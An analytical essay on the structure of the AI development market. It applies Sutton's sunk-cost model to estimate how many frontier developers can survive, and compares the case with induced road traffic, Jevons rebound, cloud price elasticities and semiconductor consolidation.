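AI developers can choose the size of their training runs. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) develops a theory of industries where firms have this kind of choice, and compares it with twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A cost is *sunk* if a firm can't recover it by leaving the market. It is an *endogenous sunk cost* if firms also choose its size to outdo each other, as they do with advertising and research. A training run fits this description, since a developer can't recover the money it spends on compute. Chips fit it less well, because their owner can rent them to someone else, as xAI did with Colossus 1.

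Let u be the quality of a model, on a scale where customers will pay twice as much for twice the quality. Suppose that reaching quality u costs

F = c × u^β

The cost level c falls when compute gets cheaper or algorithms improve. The exponent β measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish. If β is 4, doubling quality multiplies the cost by sixteen, and raising quality by 1 per cent raises the cost by about 4 per cent.

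Customers buy whatever gives them the most quality per dollar, so every product that sells at all must have the same price per unit of quality. A firm with a better model can charge more for it while its cost of serving a customer stays the same. Under Cournot competition, a firm whose quality is r times that of its N − 1 rivals earns

gross profit = S × [1 − (N − 1) ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)]²

At r = 1 this is S/N², as before. The number of firms then follows in four steps.

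1. Starting from equal quality, a firm that improves its model by 1 per cent gains 1 per cent of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ in gross profit. This comes from differentiating the formula above at r = 1.
2. The same improvement adds 1 per cent of βF to its costs.
3. Each firm keeps improving its model until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when 2S(N − 1)²/N³ = βF.
4. Firms enter until gross profit only just covers the outlay, so F = S/N². Put this into step 3 and divide both sides by 2S/N²:

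(N − 1)²/N = β/2

In this result, the number of firms doesn't depend on the size of the market or the level of costs. Each firm's outlay is S/N², which depends on customer spending but not on the price of compute. If that price falls to a quarter, the same firms spend the same amount and train better models. If the market becomes four times larger, the same firms spend four times as much.

| β | Number of firms, N | Each firm's outlay as a share of its sales | Gain in quality when c falls fourfold |
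|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 38% | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 | 27% | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 6.9 | 15% | 1.15 times |

Since firms come in whole numbers, these markets would hold two, three and six.

The market holds more firms when quality is more expensive to improve. With β at 10, doubling quality multiplies its cost by more than a thousand, so firms soon find that further improvement isn't worth the money. They spend a smaller share of their sales on quality, and the market's gross profit can support more of them. With β at 2, improvement is cheap enough that each firm keeps trying to overtake the others, and spending rises until only two or three can afford it.

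In this model, a follower whose quality is too low sells nothing, because its rivals offer better value even when it charges no more than its running costs. For all three values of β, this happens when the follower spends about 15 per cent as much as each of its rivals. N is therefore close to the number of developers at the relative frontier, which has a cut-off of a tenth.

### Sutton's version and a simpler one

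Sutton's own cost function is slightly more general. He adds a set-up cost, σ, that a firm must pay even for the lowest quality it can sell, so that F = σ + c × (u^β − 1). Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate his equation for the number of firms. In the notation used here it becomes

(N − 1)²/N = (β/2) × [1 − (σ − c) × N²/S]

If σ equals c, the bracket is 1 and the shorter formula is exact. Otherwise, the extra term shrinks as the market grows, and N approaches the same limit. When set-up costs are high, N approaches the limit from below, so growth brings in some firms at first. When set-up costs are low, many firms enter while the market is small, and some have to leave once the others start competing on quality.

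In Ford and Stern's numerical example, with low set-up costs and β at 2, the number of firms falls from about 3.1 to 2.7 as S rises from 1,000 to 10,000, while the quality that customers get per dollar almost triples. Ford and Stern use this to argue that customers can be better off in a more concentrated market. This is a fair point about price and quality, but the model doesn't account for concerns about political power or safety.

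*Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) describes a simpler model by the economist Richard Schmalensee, with much the same result. Prices are fixed, and firms compete only by advertising. A firm's market share is its advertising budget raised to a power k, divided by the sum of all firms' budgets each raised to k. In a very large market, the number of firms tends to k ÷ (k − 1), which is three if k is 1.5 and six if k is 1.2. If k is 1 or less, the number grows without limit. The cap on the number of firms thus depends on customers moving readily to whichever firm spends most. If they are slow to switch, extra advertising wins too little business to set off an escalation in spending.

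All of this concerns the maximum number of firms a market can hold, and many markets hold fewer. Sutton's later survey, *Market Structure* (2007), calls the method the "bounds approach" and reviews attempts to use it to explain why some industries are more concentrated than others.

β is hard to estimate for AI because it depends on what customers would pay for a better model. The scaling law used by Gundlach and colleagues, in which halving the removable loss takes almost ninety times as much compute, allows a rough estimate. If customers would pay twice as much for that improvement, β is about 6.5 and the formula gives five firms. If they would pay four times as much, β is about 3.2 and the formula gives 3.3 firms. Putting a dollar value on loss is guesswork, and compute is only part of the cost of development. Still, the model gives dozens of leading firms only under rather extreme assumptions.

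### How well AI development fits

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find a cost structure close to the one Sutton had in mind. Developers pay a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller one each time they adapt the model to a new use, and relatively little to answer each question. A developer with more customers can spread its training costs over all of them, which creates economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, since the same model can check code, edit a manuscript and plan a holiday. A competitor that builds a model for only one of these uses has to recover its costs from a much smaller market.

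Prices seemed to be under heavy pressure when Korinek and Vipra wrote. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in under twenty months, and observers thought the leading laboratories barely covered their variable costs. The models were also close substitutes. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google DeepMind's about 55 per cent of the time. Korinek and Vipra describe the competition as close to Bertrand, the case in which the fixed-cost model ends with a single firm. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* (2026) also describes models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low. If customers do switch that easily, k in the advertising model is probably well above 1.

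The same paper also has evidence of easy entry. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that users rated above the original GPT-4, and xAI had risen to third place within seventeen months of its founding. But OpenAI had also surpassed the original GPT-4 by then, so beating it did not put a laboratory at the frontier. xAI did join the leaders, and Korinek and Vipra take this to show how contestable the market is for anyone willing to spend enough. An entrant can match the leaders' quality by spending as much as they do, but Sutton's theory concerns how many firms can do that and earn the money back.

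The OECD reports that the number of developers working on language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, yet it calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and attributes this to high entry costs. One would expect this pattern if the access effect works at fixed levels while the leaders keep spending more.

Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could become more concentrated than costs alone would make it, in two ways. The market might *tip*, with an early lead attracting more customers, who strengthen the lead, until one firm has nearly the whole market. Or a company might integrate vertically, controlling both the models and the things that developers or customers need, such as cloud computing or office software. In 2024, large technology companies already had stakes in most of the prominent start-ups, including Microsoft's in OpenAI and Mistral, and Amazon's and Alphabet's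 in Anthropic. Microsoft also hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, another developer, alongside a $650 million licensing deal, which removed a competitor without a formal takeover. The published version of the paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), adds that economies of scale and scope may push the industry towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several.

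Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, also expect a concentrated market, but for a different reason. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep rivals out for long. Google's search engine and Amazon's shop rested on technology that competitors understood well, and these companies stayed ahead anyway. What protects a leader, in their view, is control of *complementary assets*, the things a firm needs besides the invention itself in order to profit from it. They list six for AI:

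- the computing environment
- the systems that serve models to users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- large stores of non-public data
- the information that users generate as they work with a model

Incumbents can ration access to these and, according to the paper, will probably limit newcomers to building applications on the incumbents' models, much as phone makers do with app developers.

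In Sutton's model, by contrast, entrants can buy what they need, and the market holds few firms because more of them could not cover their costs. Making compute cheaper for everyone would then not increase the number of firms. If Azoulay and colleagues are right, some firms would enter and survive if they could get the necessary assets, so wider access to compute could add developers, provided compute is the asset they lack. A newcomer with plenty of chips but no users would still lack the data that users generate.

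"We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", a Google memo leaked in 2023, argued the opposite. It predicted that open-source developers would overtake the large companies because adapting an open model was getting so cheap. Few would now say this has happened among developers who train from scratch, though the memo's argument describes the spread of adapted models quite well.

### Niches, losses and copies

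Sutton's model assumes that all customers want the same thing from an AI model. If they differ, a firm can survive by serving some of them especially well. Duvall and Ford note that differentiation opens niches for entrants, at least while a market is small. A hospital might prefer a model trained on medical records, and a phone maker needs one small enough to run on a phone. A small model also costs less to run, so it can find buyers even if its training budget is a tiny fraction of the leaders'. Specialists add to the number of developers above a fixed threshold if their training runs are large enough. They add to the number at the relative frontier only if a niche brings in enough revenue to pay for a run within a tenth of the largest. Economies of scope make this less likely, because general models keep expanding into the niches.

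The condition that firms cover their costs is also doubtful for AI. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023. Microsoft alone had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Other developers have a parent company or a government behind them and may continue for years without making a profit.

How much outside funding changes the number of firms depends on its form. If a funder gives each firm a fixed sum that covers half of its outlay, gross profit from customers needs to cover only the other half, and the right-hand side of the formula doubles from β/2 to β. With β at 4, the number of firms rises from 3.7 to 5.8. But if the funder pays half of whatever a firm spends on training, the number stays at 3.7. This percentage subsidy has the same effect as cheaper compute, because every firm responds by training a larger model. A fixed sum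 also loses its effect as the market grows, because it becomes small relative to what customers pay.

Unlike a government or a patient parent company, investors expect to get their money back eventually, through a share of a future market. If ten firms raise money by expecting to be among the four that survive, there are more leading developers now than the market will support later. A shake-out should follow, though the theory does not help predict when.

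Sutton's model also applies less well when firms can imitate each other. In the model, all firms pay the same price for quality, but a follower that distils a leader's outputs or copies its published methods pays less. The leader then has less reason to spend, because rivals soon share the benefit, and a slower escalation in spending leaves room for more firms. Imitation probably improves followers' models more than it enlarges their training runs, so a count based on compute would miss much of its effect.

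Open-weight models can also take away a developer's customers. Korinek and Vipra observe that Meta entered late with Llama, a model clearly below the frontier, and that competition had effectively pushed Llama's price to zero. Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising, unlike a developer that hoped to sell a model no better than Llama.

Azoulay and colleagues nonetheless hope that one "rogue" giant might keep the ecosystem open by giving models away to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind, but that hope looks weaker now. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a commercial decision that a firm can reverse, and a revised version notes that Meta introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Alibaba may now be the better example. It releases many of its Qwen models and charges for hosting them, and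 others have published over 150,000 derivatives.

Xu and colleagues also describe how an incumbent can keep customers who could switch. A company that builds a product on one family of models learns how those models behave and where they fail, and some of this knowledge is useless with a competitor's model. In their formal model, the incumbent may charge a low fee at first so that customers build up this experience. A subsidy for using models can then leave customers paying more, because under some conditions the incumbent raises its fee by more than the subsidy. This learning has a mixed effect on the number of firms, since it dampens the escalation in spending by making customers less likely to switch, but also protects the firms that already have those customers.

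### If quality moves into running costs

So far, better models have required more spending before the first sale. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that selling language models has resembled selling software, with high development costs and a low cost for each extra customer, which pushes an industry towards a handful of firms. If developers instead put the next hundredfold increase in compute into inference, improving performance by using more compute on each answer, he argues that the cost of each extra customer would rise, "perhaps allowing more room for smaller players in the industry".

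He roughly estimates how large the change could be, using a model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 10^13 tokens, that writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Leaving out constant factors, training takes 10^25 operations and each answer takes 10^15. Suppose a small firm sells a billion answers over the model's life and a large one sells 100 billion.

| | Small firm: compute per answer, training included | Large firm: compute per answer, training included | Ratio |
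|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens per answer | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 10 |
| 100,000 tokens per answer | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1.1 |

When answers are short, the small firm needs ten times as much compute per answer as the large one, and nearly all of it goes to training. When each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the small firm needs about 10 per cent more compute per answer than the large one.

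In Sutton's model, higher running costs alone don't change the number of firms, because they don't appear in S/N². Ord's argument also requires sunk costs to stop growing. When he wrote, attempts to go well beyond GPT-4's scale in the initial training had reportedly brought only modest gains. If larger training runs no longer won customers, F would be roughly fixed and the simple formula √(S/F) would apply again. If customers then spent four times as much on long answers, the market would support twice as many developers. Polo mentions a related result by Avner Shaked and Sutton, in which only a limited number of firms survive if better quality raises fixed costs rather than the cost of each unit.

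However, heavy inference has a drawback for small firms. Ord points out that it makes open-weight models less attractive, since whoever downloads one must pay for the computation to run it. It also favours companies with cheap access to chips, such as the large cloud companies.

Ord also considers the possibility that developers use the extra inference during training. A model that reasons at length can produce better data for the next model to learn from. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way, by repeatedly training a network to predict the moves that the same network chose after a long search. The cost of this compute is sunk before the first sale, so it belongs in F, and the pressure to outspend rivals returns. Recent practice combines both possibilities. About half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and its total spending is still growing, so developers' upfront costs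 are rising fast. The room that Ord hoped for has probably not opened up at the relative frontier.

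## What studies of induced demand and rebound measure

Sutton's theory predicts how firms respond when compute gets cheaper. Other economists have measured such responses directly, mostly for roads and energy, and people who discuss AI often cite two of their results: new motorway lanes fill up with new traffic, and more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Both results measure total use, in kilometres driven or tonnes burned, rather than the number of drivers or of firms running engines. They therefore bear only indirectly on the number of developers, whether at a fixed threshold or at the relative frontier.

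### Wider roads and better engines

*Induced demand* is use that occurs only because capacity was added. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) explains it with supply and demand. The main deterrent to driving on a busy road is the time it takes. Each extra car slows the others, so a kilometre takes longer as traffic rises, and people keep joining the road until another kilometre is no longer worth the time. A new lane makes driving faster at any given level of traffic. More people then drive, or drive further, until congestion again makes an extra kilometre not worth the time.

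The economist William Stanley Jevons described a different mechanism in 1865, when he observed that Britain's coal consumption had risen as steam engines became more efficient. An engine that does the same work with half the coal saves coal in every existing use. It also makes steam power cheaper, so factories and railways use more of it. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) describes the outcome as a competition between these two effects. The *rebound* is the part of the expected saving that the extra use cancels. If the extra use exceeds the expected saving, total consumption rises, which economists call *backfire* or the Jevons paradox.

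Installing more chips resembles adding lanes to a road, but the comparison is less informative than it might seem, because a chip loses value while it sits idle and its owner would rather cut the price than leave it unused. Total use therefore grows roughly in step with capacity however customers behave, and their behaviour affects the price instead. Improving an algorithm is more like improving an engine, and it raises Jevons's question of whether a developer that needs fewer operations for a given model could end up using fewer chips or more. When the chips themselves get cheaper, the saving is in money, so the question is whether total spending on compute rises.

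### Where the new traffic came from

Duranton and Turner studied 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. For each area they measured the interstate highways in lane-kilometres (length multiplied by the number of lanes) and the traffic in vehicle-kilometres. They estimated an elasticity, the percentage by which traffic rises when lane-kilometres rise by 1 per cent.

Traffic also influences road building. A government may build where it expects a city to grow, or it may build to help a city in decline, and either would distort a simple comparison. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for *instruments*, things that influenced where the highways went but have no other connection with how much people drive now. They used the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railway lines of 1898, and a 1947 plan for the interstate network. Road builders often followed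 old railway routes, which were chosen without regard to traffic in 1993.

Comparing cities with one another gives an elasticity of 0.86, and comparing changes within cities gives 1.00. The preferred estimate, which uses the instruments, is 1.03. Earlier studies mostly found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, but they covered single states or small groups of counties and did less to rule out the possibility that traffic was leading to road building. At an elasticity of about 1, a city that adds 10 per cent more lanes gets 10 per cent more traffic, and each lane is as crowded as before. The cost of driving therefore returns to its old level while traffic is higher, which can only happen if the demand for driving is very elastic. An earlier version of Duranton and Turner's paper estimated that demand separately and found that it was very elastic.

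They also worked out where the traffic came from when an average area added 10 per cent to its interstates.

| Source | Share of the new traffic |
|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| More driving by households already there | 9–39% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0–10% |

The ranges are wide because each depends on a series of estimates. The household range starts from survey data, in which 10 per cent more interstate is associated with about 1.1 per cent more driving per household. The survey doesn't record which roads people used. If they spread the extra driving over all roads, it explains 9 per cent of the new interstate traffic, and if they did all of it on interstates, it explains 39 per cent. The lower ends of the four ranges add up to 33 per cent and the upper ends to 99 per cent, so these sources could account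 for anywhere from a third to nearly all of the new traffic.

Economists say that use grows on the *extensive margin* when there are more users, and on the *intensive margin* when each existing user does more. Increased household driving belongs to the intensive margin. Migration, which explains between a twentieth and a fifth of the new traffic, belongs to the extensive margin for the city but adds no drivers to the country as a whole. Increased trucking could belong to either, because new haulage companies may have opened or existing ones may have sent their trucks on more trips. Duranton and Turner find that employment in trucking and warehousing rises with interstate capacity, but existing companies may have done the hiring.

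The best-known finding on induced demand, that use grows in proportion to capacity, is compatible with a small increase in the number of users. A cloud company that doubled its capacity might likewise fill it with larger jobs from existing customers and with customers who left another provider.

### Price, quantity and spending

For energy and computing, researchers usually measure the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^ε and spending by 2^ε/2.

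| Elasticity | Quantity after the price halves | Spending | Share of the expected saving lost to rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2.00 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 1.15 times | 130% |

The last column applies when the price halves because of an efficiency gain, such as a better algorithm that halves the compute needed for each task. Total compute would fall by half if people bought the same number of tasks as before. Because the lower price leads them to buy more, total compute falls by only 29 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and rises by 15 per cent at 1.2. A rise in total compute is called backfire, and it occurs only when the elasticity is above 1.

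For buyers to take up a 10 per cent increase in chip supply, the price has to fall by about 17 per cent if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, and by about 8 per cent if it is 1.2.

A subsidy works in a similar way, as Hull and Sattath show for a proposal to have cryptocurrency miners perform useful calculations. The mining reward would subsidise those calculations, and because the reward is a fixed sum, the discount on each unit shrinks as people buy more. In their example, the subsidy equals a quarter of what buyers previously spent. With a starting elasticity of 3, the price falls by a sixth and use rises by half. With a starting elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 22 per cent and use rises by only 11 per cent. The model describes the market's total demand, not the number of buyers.

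Researchers have disputed for decades whether backfire is common. The economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes argued that greater energy efficiency raises a country's total energy use. Harry Saunders later used a standard model of economic growth to work out the conditions under which this happens. Hull and Sattath cite his work and a 2009 review by Steve Sorrell, which covers the evidence for backfire and the controversy about it.

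One reason for doubt is that energy is only part of what a service costs. If electricity makes up 40 per cent of the cost of a computation, a share Hull and Sattath use as an illustration, halving the electricity per computation lowers the total cost by only 20 per cent. People would have to buy twice as many computations to use as much electricity as before, and a 20 per cent price cut doubles purchases only if the elasticity is about 3.1. Most efficiency gains save a resource that makes up only part of the cost, so an elasticity slightly above 1 is usually far too low to offset the saving.

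The full extent of rebound is also hard to measure. A household with a more efficient heater may keep the house warmer, which is direct rebound, and spend the rest of its savings on a flight, which is indirect rebound. Cheaper energy services can also change what a whole economy produces. An elasticity for heating measures only the direct rebound. People who argue that backfire occurs tend to rely on the economy-wide effects, where it is hardest to estimate what would have happened without the efficiency gain.

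### Estimates for cloud machines and language models

Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016), in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, compared demand for three ways of obtaining computing. Demand was extremely inelastic for both buying and renting servers, and modestly elastic for public clouds, where customers share a provider's machines. Hull and Sattath report the cloud elasticity as 1.2, for Amazon's service in 2013.

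Newer studies find that demand responds less to price. Hull and Sattath cite *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (Jin, Peng and Wang, 2026) for average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 across groups of virtual machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. They also cite *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (Brand and colleagues, 2025) for an elasticity of about 0.5. That paper studies the choice between on-demand machines and cheaper *spot* machines, which the provider can take back at short notice. If the price halved, elasticities between 0.5 and 0.94 would imply that spending falls by between 4 and 29 per cent.

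The drop from 1.2 to below 1 may mean the market has matured, or may only reflect differences in method. Hull and Sattath warn that all three studies cover rented virtual machines, which are not the same as compute in general. A developer renting chips for a large training run is a very unusual cloud customer, and its response to price could differ greatly from the average.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed estimates for language models. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the token. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so the data show how sales of a given model respond to price. The dataset has 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one provider on one day.

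A simple comparison across all models gives a price elasticity of 0.55. This is too low, because better models cost more and also sell more, which hides part of the response to price. Comparing providers of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also controls for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

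Even an elasticity of 1.11 would not show that total demand for tokens is elastic. If one host cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 per cent more tokens, all the extra sales might come from customers who would otherwise have used another host, leaving the market's total unchanged. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is well below 1 in the short run, and that their results are evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox. The cloud estimates for separate groups of machines are open to the same objection, because customers can switch between groups.

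Demand may respond differently to prices in the long run. A firm can take a year to decide whether to build a language model into its product, and it won't reconsider because of one day's price change. Demirer and colleagues think that year-on-year price falls could still increase use substantially, which would fit the rapid growth in tokens across the industry. Their method relies on daily changes, so it cannot detect this effect.

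### Movement along a curve and shifts of the curve

An elasticity describes movement along a demand curve, which is how the amount people buy changes with price while everything else stays the same. The whole curve can also shift. If incomes rise or someone invents a new use for the product, people buy more at every price. Many claims about induced demand confuse such shifts with movement along the curve.

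Between 1983 and 2003, interstate highway traffic in the average area of Duranton and Turner's sample more than doubled, while lane-kilometres grew by 12 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.03, the new lanes account for a rise in traffic of about 13 per cent. The rest of the growth must have had other causes, such as population growth of about a quarter. Attributing all of the traffic growth to the new lanes would therefore overstate their effect several times over.

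Attributing all the growth in data-centre computing to efficiency gains would also overstate their effect. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation performed in the world's data centres rose by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6 per cent. Each computation thus needed about a sixth as much electricity as before. If the whole increase in computation were a response to this gain, the implied elasticity would be about 1.03, just enough for backfire. But social media, video streaming and cloud computing also spread in those years, and much of the increase would probably have happened with less efficient machines too, so the response to efficiency alone must have been weaker.

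Cloud prices fell more slowly. The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020) cites an estimate that the price of cloud processing halved between 2009 and the end of 2016. Even at the old elasticity of 1.2, that drop would have increased use only 2.3 times. Any growth beyond that came from a shift in demand, for instance as firms learned to do without their own servers.

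Demand for AI compute must also have shifted outwards by more than supply grew. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Along a fixed demand curve with an elasticity of 1, the rental price would have had to fall to about a third of its previous level for buyers to absorb it all, but it rose in early 2026. A rise in total use is therefore very weak evidence of how much use the new capacity induced.

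Whether the growth in token use was a movement along the demand curve or a shift of the curve depends on how the product is defined. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, so if the product is a token of that quality, buyers moved a long way down the curve. But they also switched to better models, and the average price they paid stayed roughly constant through 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. If the product is a token of any quality, its price hardly changed, and the growth in use came from better models shifting the curve.

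### The same total with different numbers of users

Total use is the number of users multiplied by the average use of each:

Q = N × q

For a small change in price, the elasticity of total use is the elasticity of the number of users plus the elasticity of use per user. If halving the price doubles total use, an elasticity of 1, there could be twice as many users, the same users could each be buying twice as much, or the increase could come from a combination of the two.

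The previous section's two models of competition, the one with a fixed training cost and Sutton's, show how misleading the total can be. The table gives each model's result when the cost of an operation falls by three quarters and customer spending stays the same.

| | Every firm needs the same run | Firms compete on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | doubles | unchanged |
| Operations per firm | unchanged | 4 times |
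| Total operations | 2 times | 4 times |
| Total spending on training | halves | unchanged |
| Elasticity of total use | 0.5 | 1 |

Demand for compute is inelastic in the first market, where the number of developers doubles, and more elastic in the second, where nobody enters. A high elasticity therefore does not show that new developers have entered. Both models are simple, and a real market could combine a high elasticity with many new developers, but one would need to observe the users themselves to know.

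More users of compute would not necessarily mean more frontier developers either. Eight H100s running for ninety days at a quarter of their peak speed perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A thousand start-ups that each rented eight chips would greatly increase the number of users without adding any developers above the threshold. But an existing developer that doubled its largest run from 6 × 10^24 to 12 × 10^24 FLOP would cross it. This growth on the intensive margin would add one to the count at a fixed threshold, though it might not change the count at the relative frontier.

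A study that could answer the question would need records from cloud companies and chip owners that identify each customer and show its monthly use before and after new capacity arrived. The records would have to separate training from inference, and training from scratch from fine-tuning, and include the size of each customer's largest run. The researcher would also need to follow customers across providers to avoid counting a developer that switched providers as a new one. Finally, capacity would have to grow in some places for reasons unrelated to demand. Delays in connecting finished data centres to the electricity grid might serve the same purpose as the old railways, provided their length did not depend on local demand.

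Some of this data exists. In addition to OpenRouter data, Demirer and colleagues had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud that show which models each firm used. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025, although most of these firms still sent over 90 per cent of their requests to a single model. Similar records could show how many customers joined after a price cut and how much existing customers increased their use. But they would cover buyers of finished models, and a company can buy many tokens without ever training a model.

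### Claims of a Jevons paradox in AI

Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency gains in AI models that reason at length will cause a strong rebound in computing use. Earlier uses of computing had natural limits. For example, people can watch only so many hours of video. A reasoning model gives better answers when it computes for longer, so in their view developers will use any gain in efficiency, even a thousandfold one, to run more computation. They describe demand as virtually unbounded.

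Demand with no upper limit need not have an elasticity greater than 1. A firm might always want more compute and still spend less on it when the price falls, if each further improvement is worth little to the firm. Wiesner and colleagues write that direct rebound requires elastic demand, but only backfire requires it, and some rebound occurs whenever people respond to price at all. They don't estimate an elasticity. Their evidence for the present is a series of construction projects and announcements by xAI, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that demand has grown but not how much greater efficiency contributed to that growth. All three companies were already training large models, so this growth is on the intensive margin.

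In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a more specific mechanism, in which companies that build products on language models redesign them when tokens get cheaper. An assistant that used to answer in one step might plan, search, check its work and keep a longer record of the conversation. If the price halves and the new design uses five times as many tokens per task, the company's spending rises to 2.5 times its earlier level with no new customers, which corresponds to an elasticity of 2.3. Zhang and Zhang derive what they call a structural Jevons paradox from such redesigns and reproduce it in a simulation.

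The mechanism is plausible, and short-run studies would miss it, since redesigning a product takes longer than switching hosts. But the simulation adds little support because it contains only the theory's own mechanisms. In this model, too, the paradox comes from an increase in compute per company. The companies that train models are a small, fixed group, and free entry applies only to companies that build products on top of those models, which are adapters or users. Zhang and Zhang also find that the advantage of having more user data can leave the market with a single developer, so total compute could rise sharply while the number of developers falls.

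Evidence on where new token use comes from is mixed. Demirer and colleagues followed usage around several major releases and found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly took demand from earlier versions, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained many users' requests without an immediate loss to other models. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented this work, reports that demand for new models rarely comes from rival creators' customers. This resembles Duranton and Turner's finding that little of the new traffic came from other roads. It suggests that much of the use is additional, but these totals don't distinguish new customers from existing customers with new projects.

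During 2025, the number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies hosting models rose from 27 to 90. Most of the new organisations released open models, while the number with closed models stayed fairly stable. Prices for a given model quality were falling at the time, so cheaper compute may have helped some of the new organisations to start. But OpenRouter was growing quickly and could have attracted organisations that already existed. Some of those it lists only modify other developers' open models, and a listing requires no minimum amount of training compute.

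## What happened to entry when a costly input became cheap

In several industries, a cheaper input or a larger market was followed by fewer competitors in some cases and more in others. Chip manufacturing narrowed to three companies at the leading edge while transistors became vastly cheaper, but investors funded many more start-ups once new companies could rent servers. In each industry, the leading group corresponds to AI developers at the relative frontier, and all the firms that can make a product of a given standard correspond to developers above a fixed threshold.

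### Cheaper transistors and fewer leading factories

Transistors are the tiny switches that a chip computes with. According to *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, engineers doubled the number on a chip about every two years from the 1960s until the 2010s. Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. By 2015 a new factory cost about $14 billion. At these rates, over forty years the number of transistors on a chip grows about a millionfold and the cost of a factory about a thousandfold. A transistor can therefore become very cheap while most companies can no longer afford the factory that makes it.

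Manufacturers improve their methods in steps called process generations, which they label in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The electronics news site Evertiq warns that companies define a generation differently and that marketing may influence the labels, so any count is approximate. The record for logic chips, which process data rather than store it, runs as follows:

- *2013.* The Chip Insider's *Consolidation in the Semiconductor Industry* (2013) reported that the number of suppliers at the leading edge had steadily shrunk. Intel was the only independent company left there that both designed and made its own logic chips.
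- *2018.* GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, gave up developing a 7-nanometre process.
- *2020.* TSMC of Taiwan was the only company making chips solely for other firms at 7 and 5 nanometres, according to Evertiq. Samsung also produced at these generations but sold chips of its own.
- *The approach to 2 nanometres, around 2026.* The market-research firm behind Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* counts three companies: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

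Only the last entry is a complete count, but the trend is clear enough. In *The wars at the leading edge have begun*, Van Gerven attributes the departures to the investment the newest processes require and the difficulty of running them.

Chipmakers could leave the leading edge and stay in the industry. Communications of the ACM notes that GlobalFoundries and others can still build very powerful products with older technology. Some manufacturers buy a used factory that is no longer at the leading edge, which EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, calls the "Mr. Frugal" strategy. Other companies only design chips and own no factory. Evertiq counts sixteen of these with revenue above $1 billion in 2020, and many of the largest lined up to have TSMC make their newest designs.

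In a comparison with AI, the cost of a transistor corresponds to the price of an operation, the newest factory to the largest training run, and the three remaining manufacturers to developers at the relative frontier. Manufacturers on older processes are the followers. The companies without factories could correspond to firms that build products on someone else's model, since both rely on an investment they could never make themselves, or to OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop their own models on rented hardware. If the second comparison is better, renting allows many more companies to work at the frontier than could own the equipment. But renting has a limit, because a factory can make small batches for many customers, while a frontier training run needs thousands of connected chips for months.

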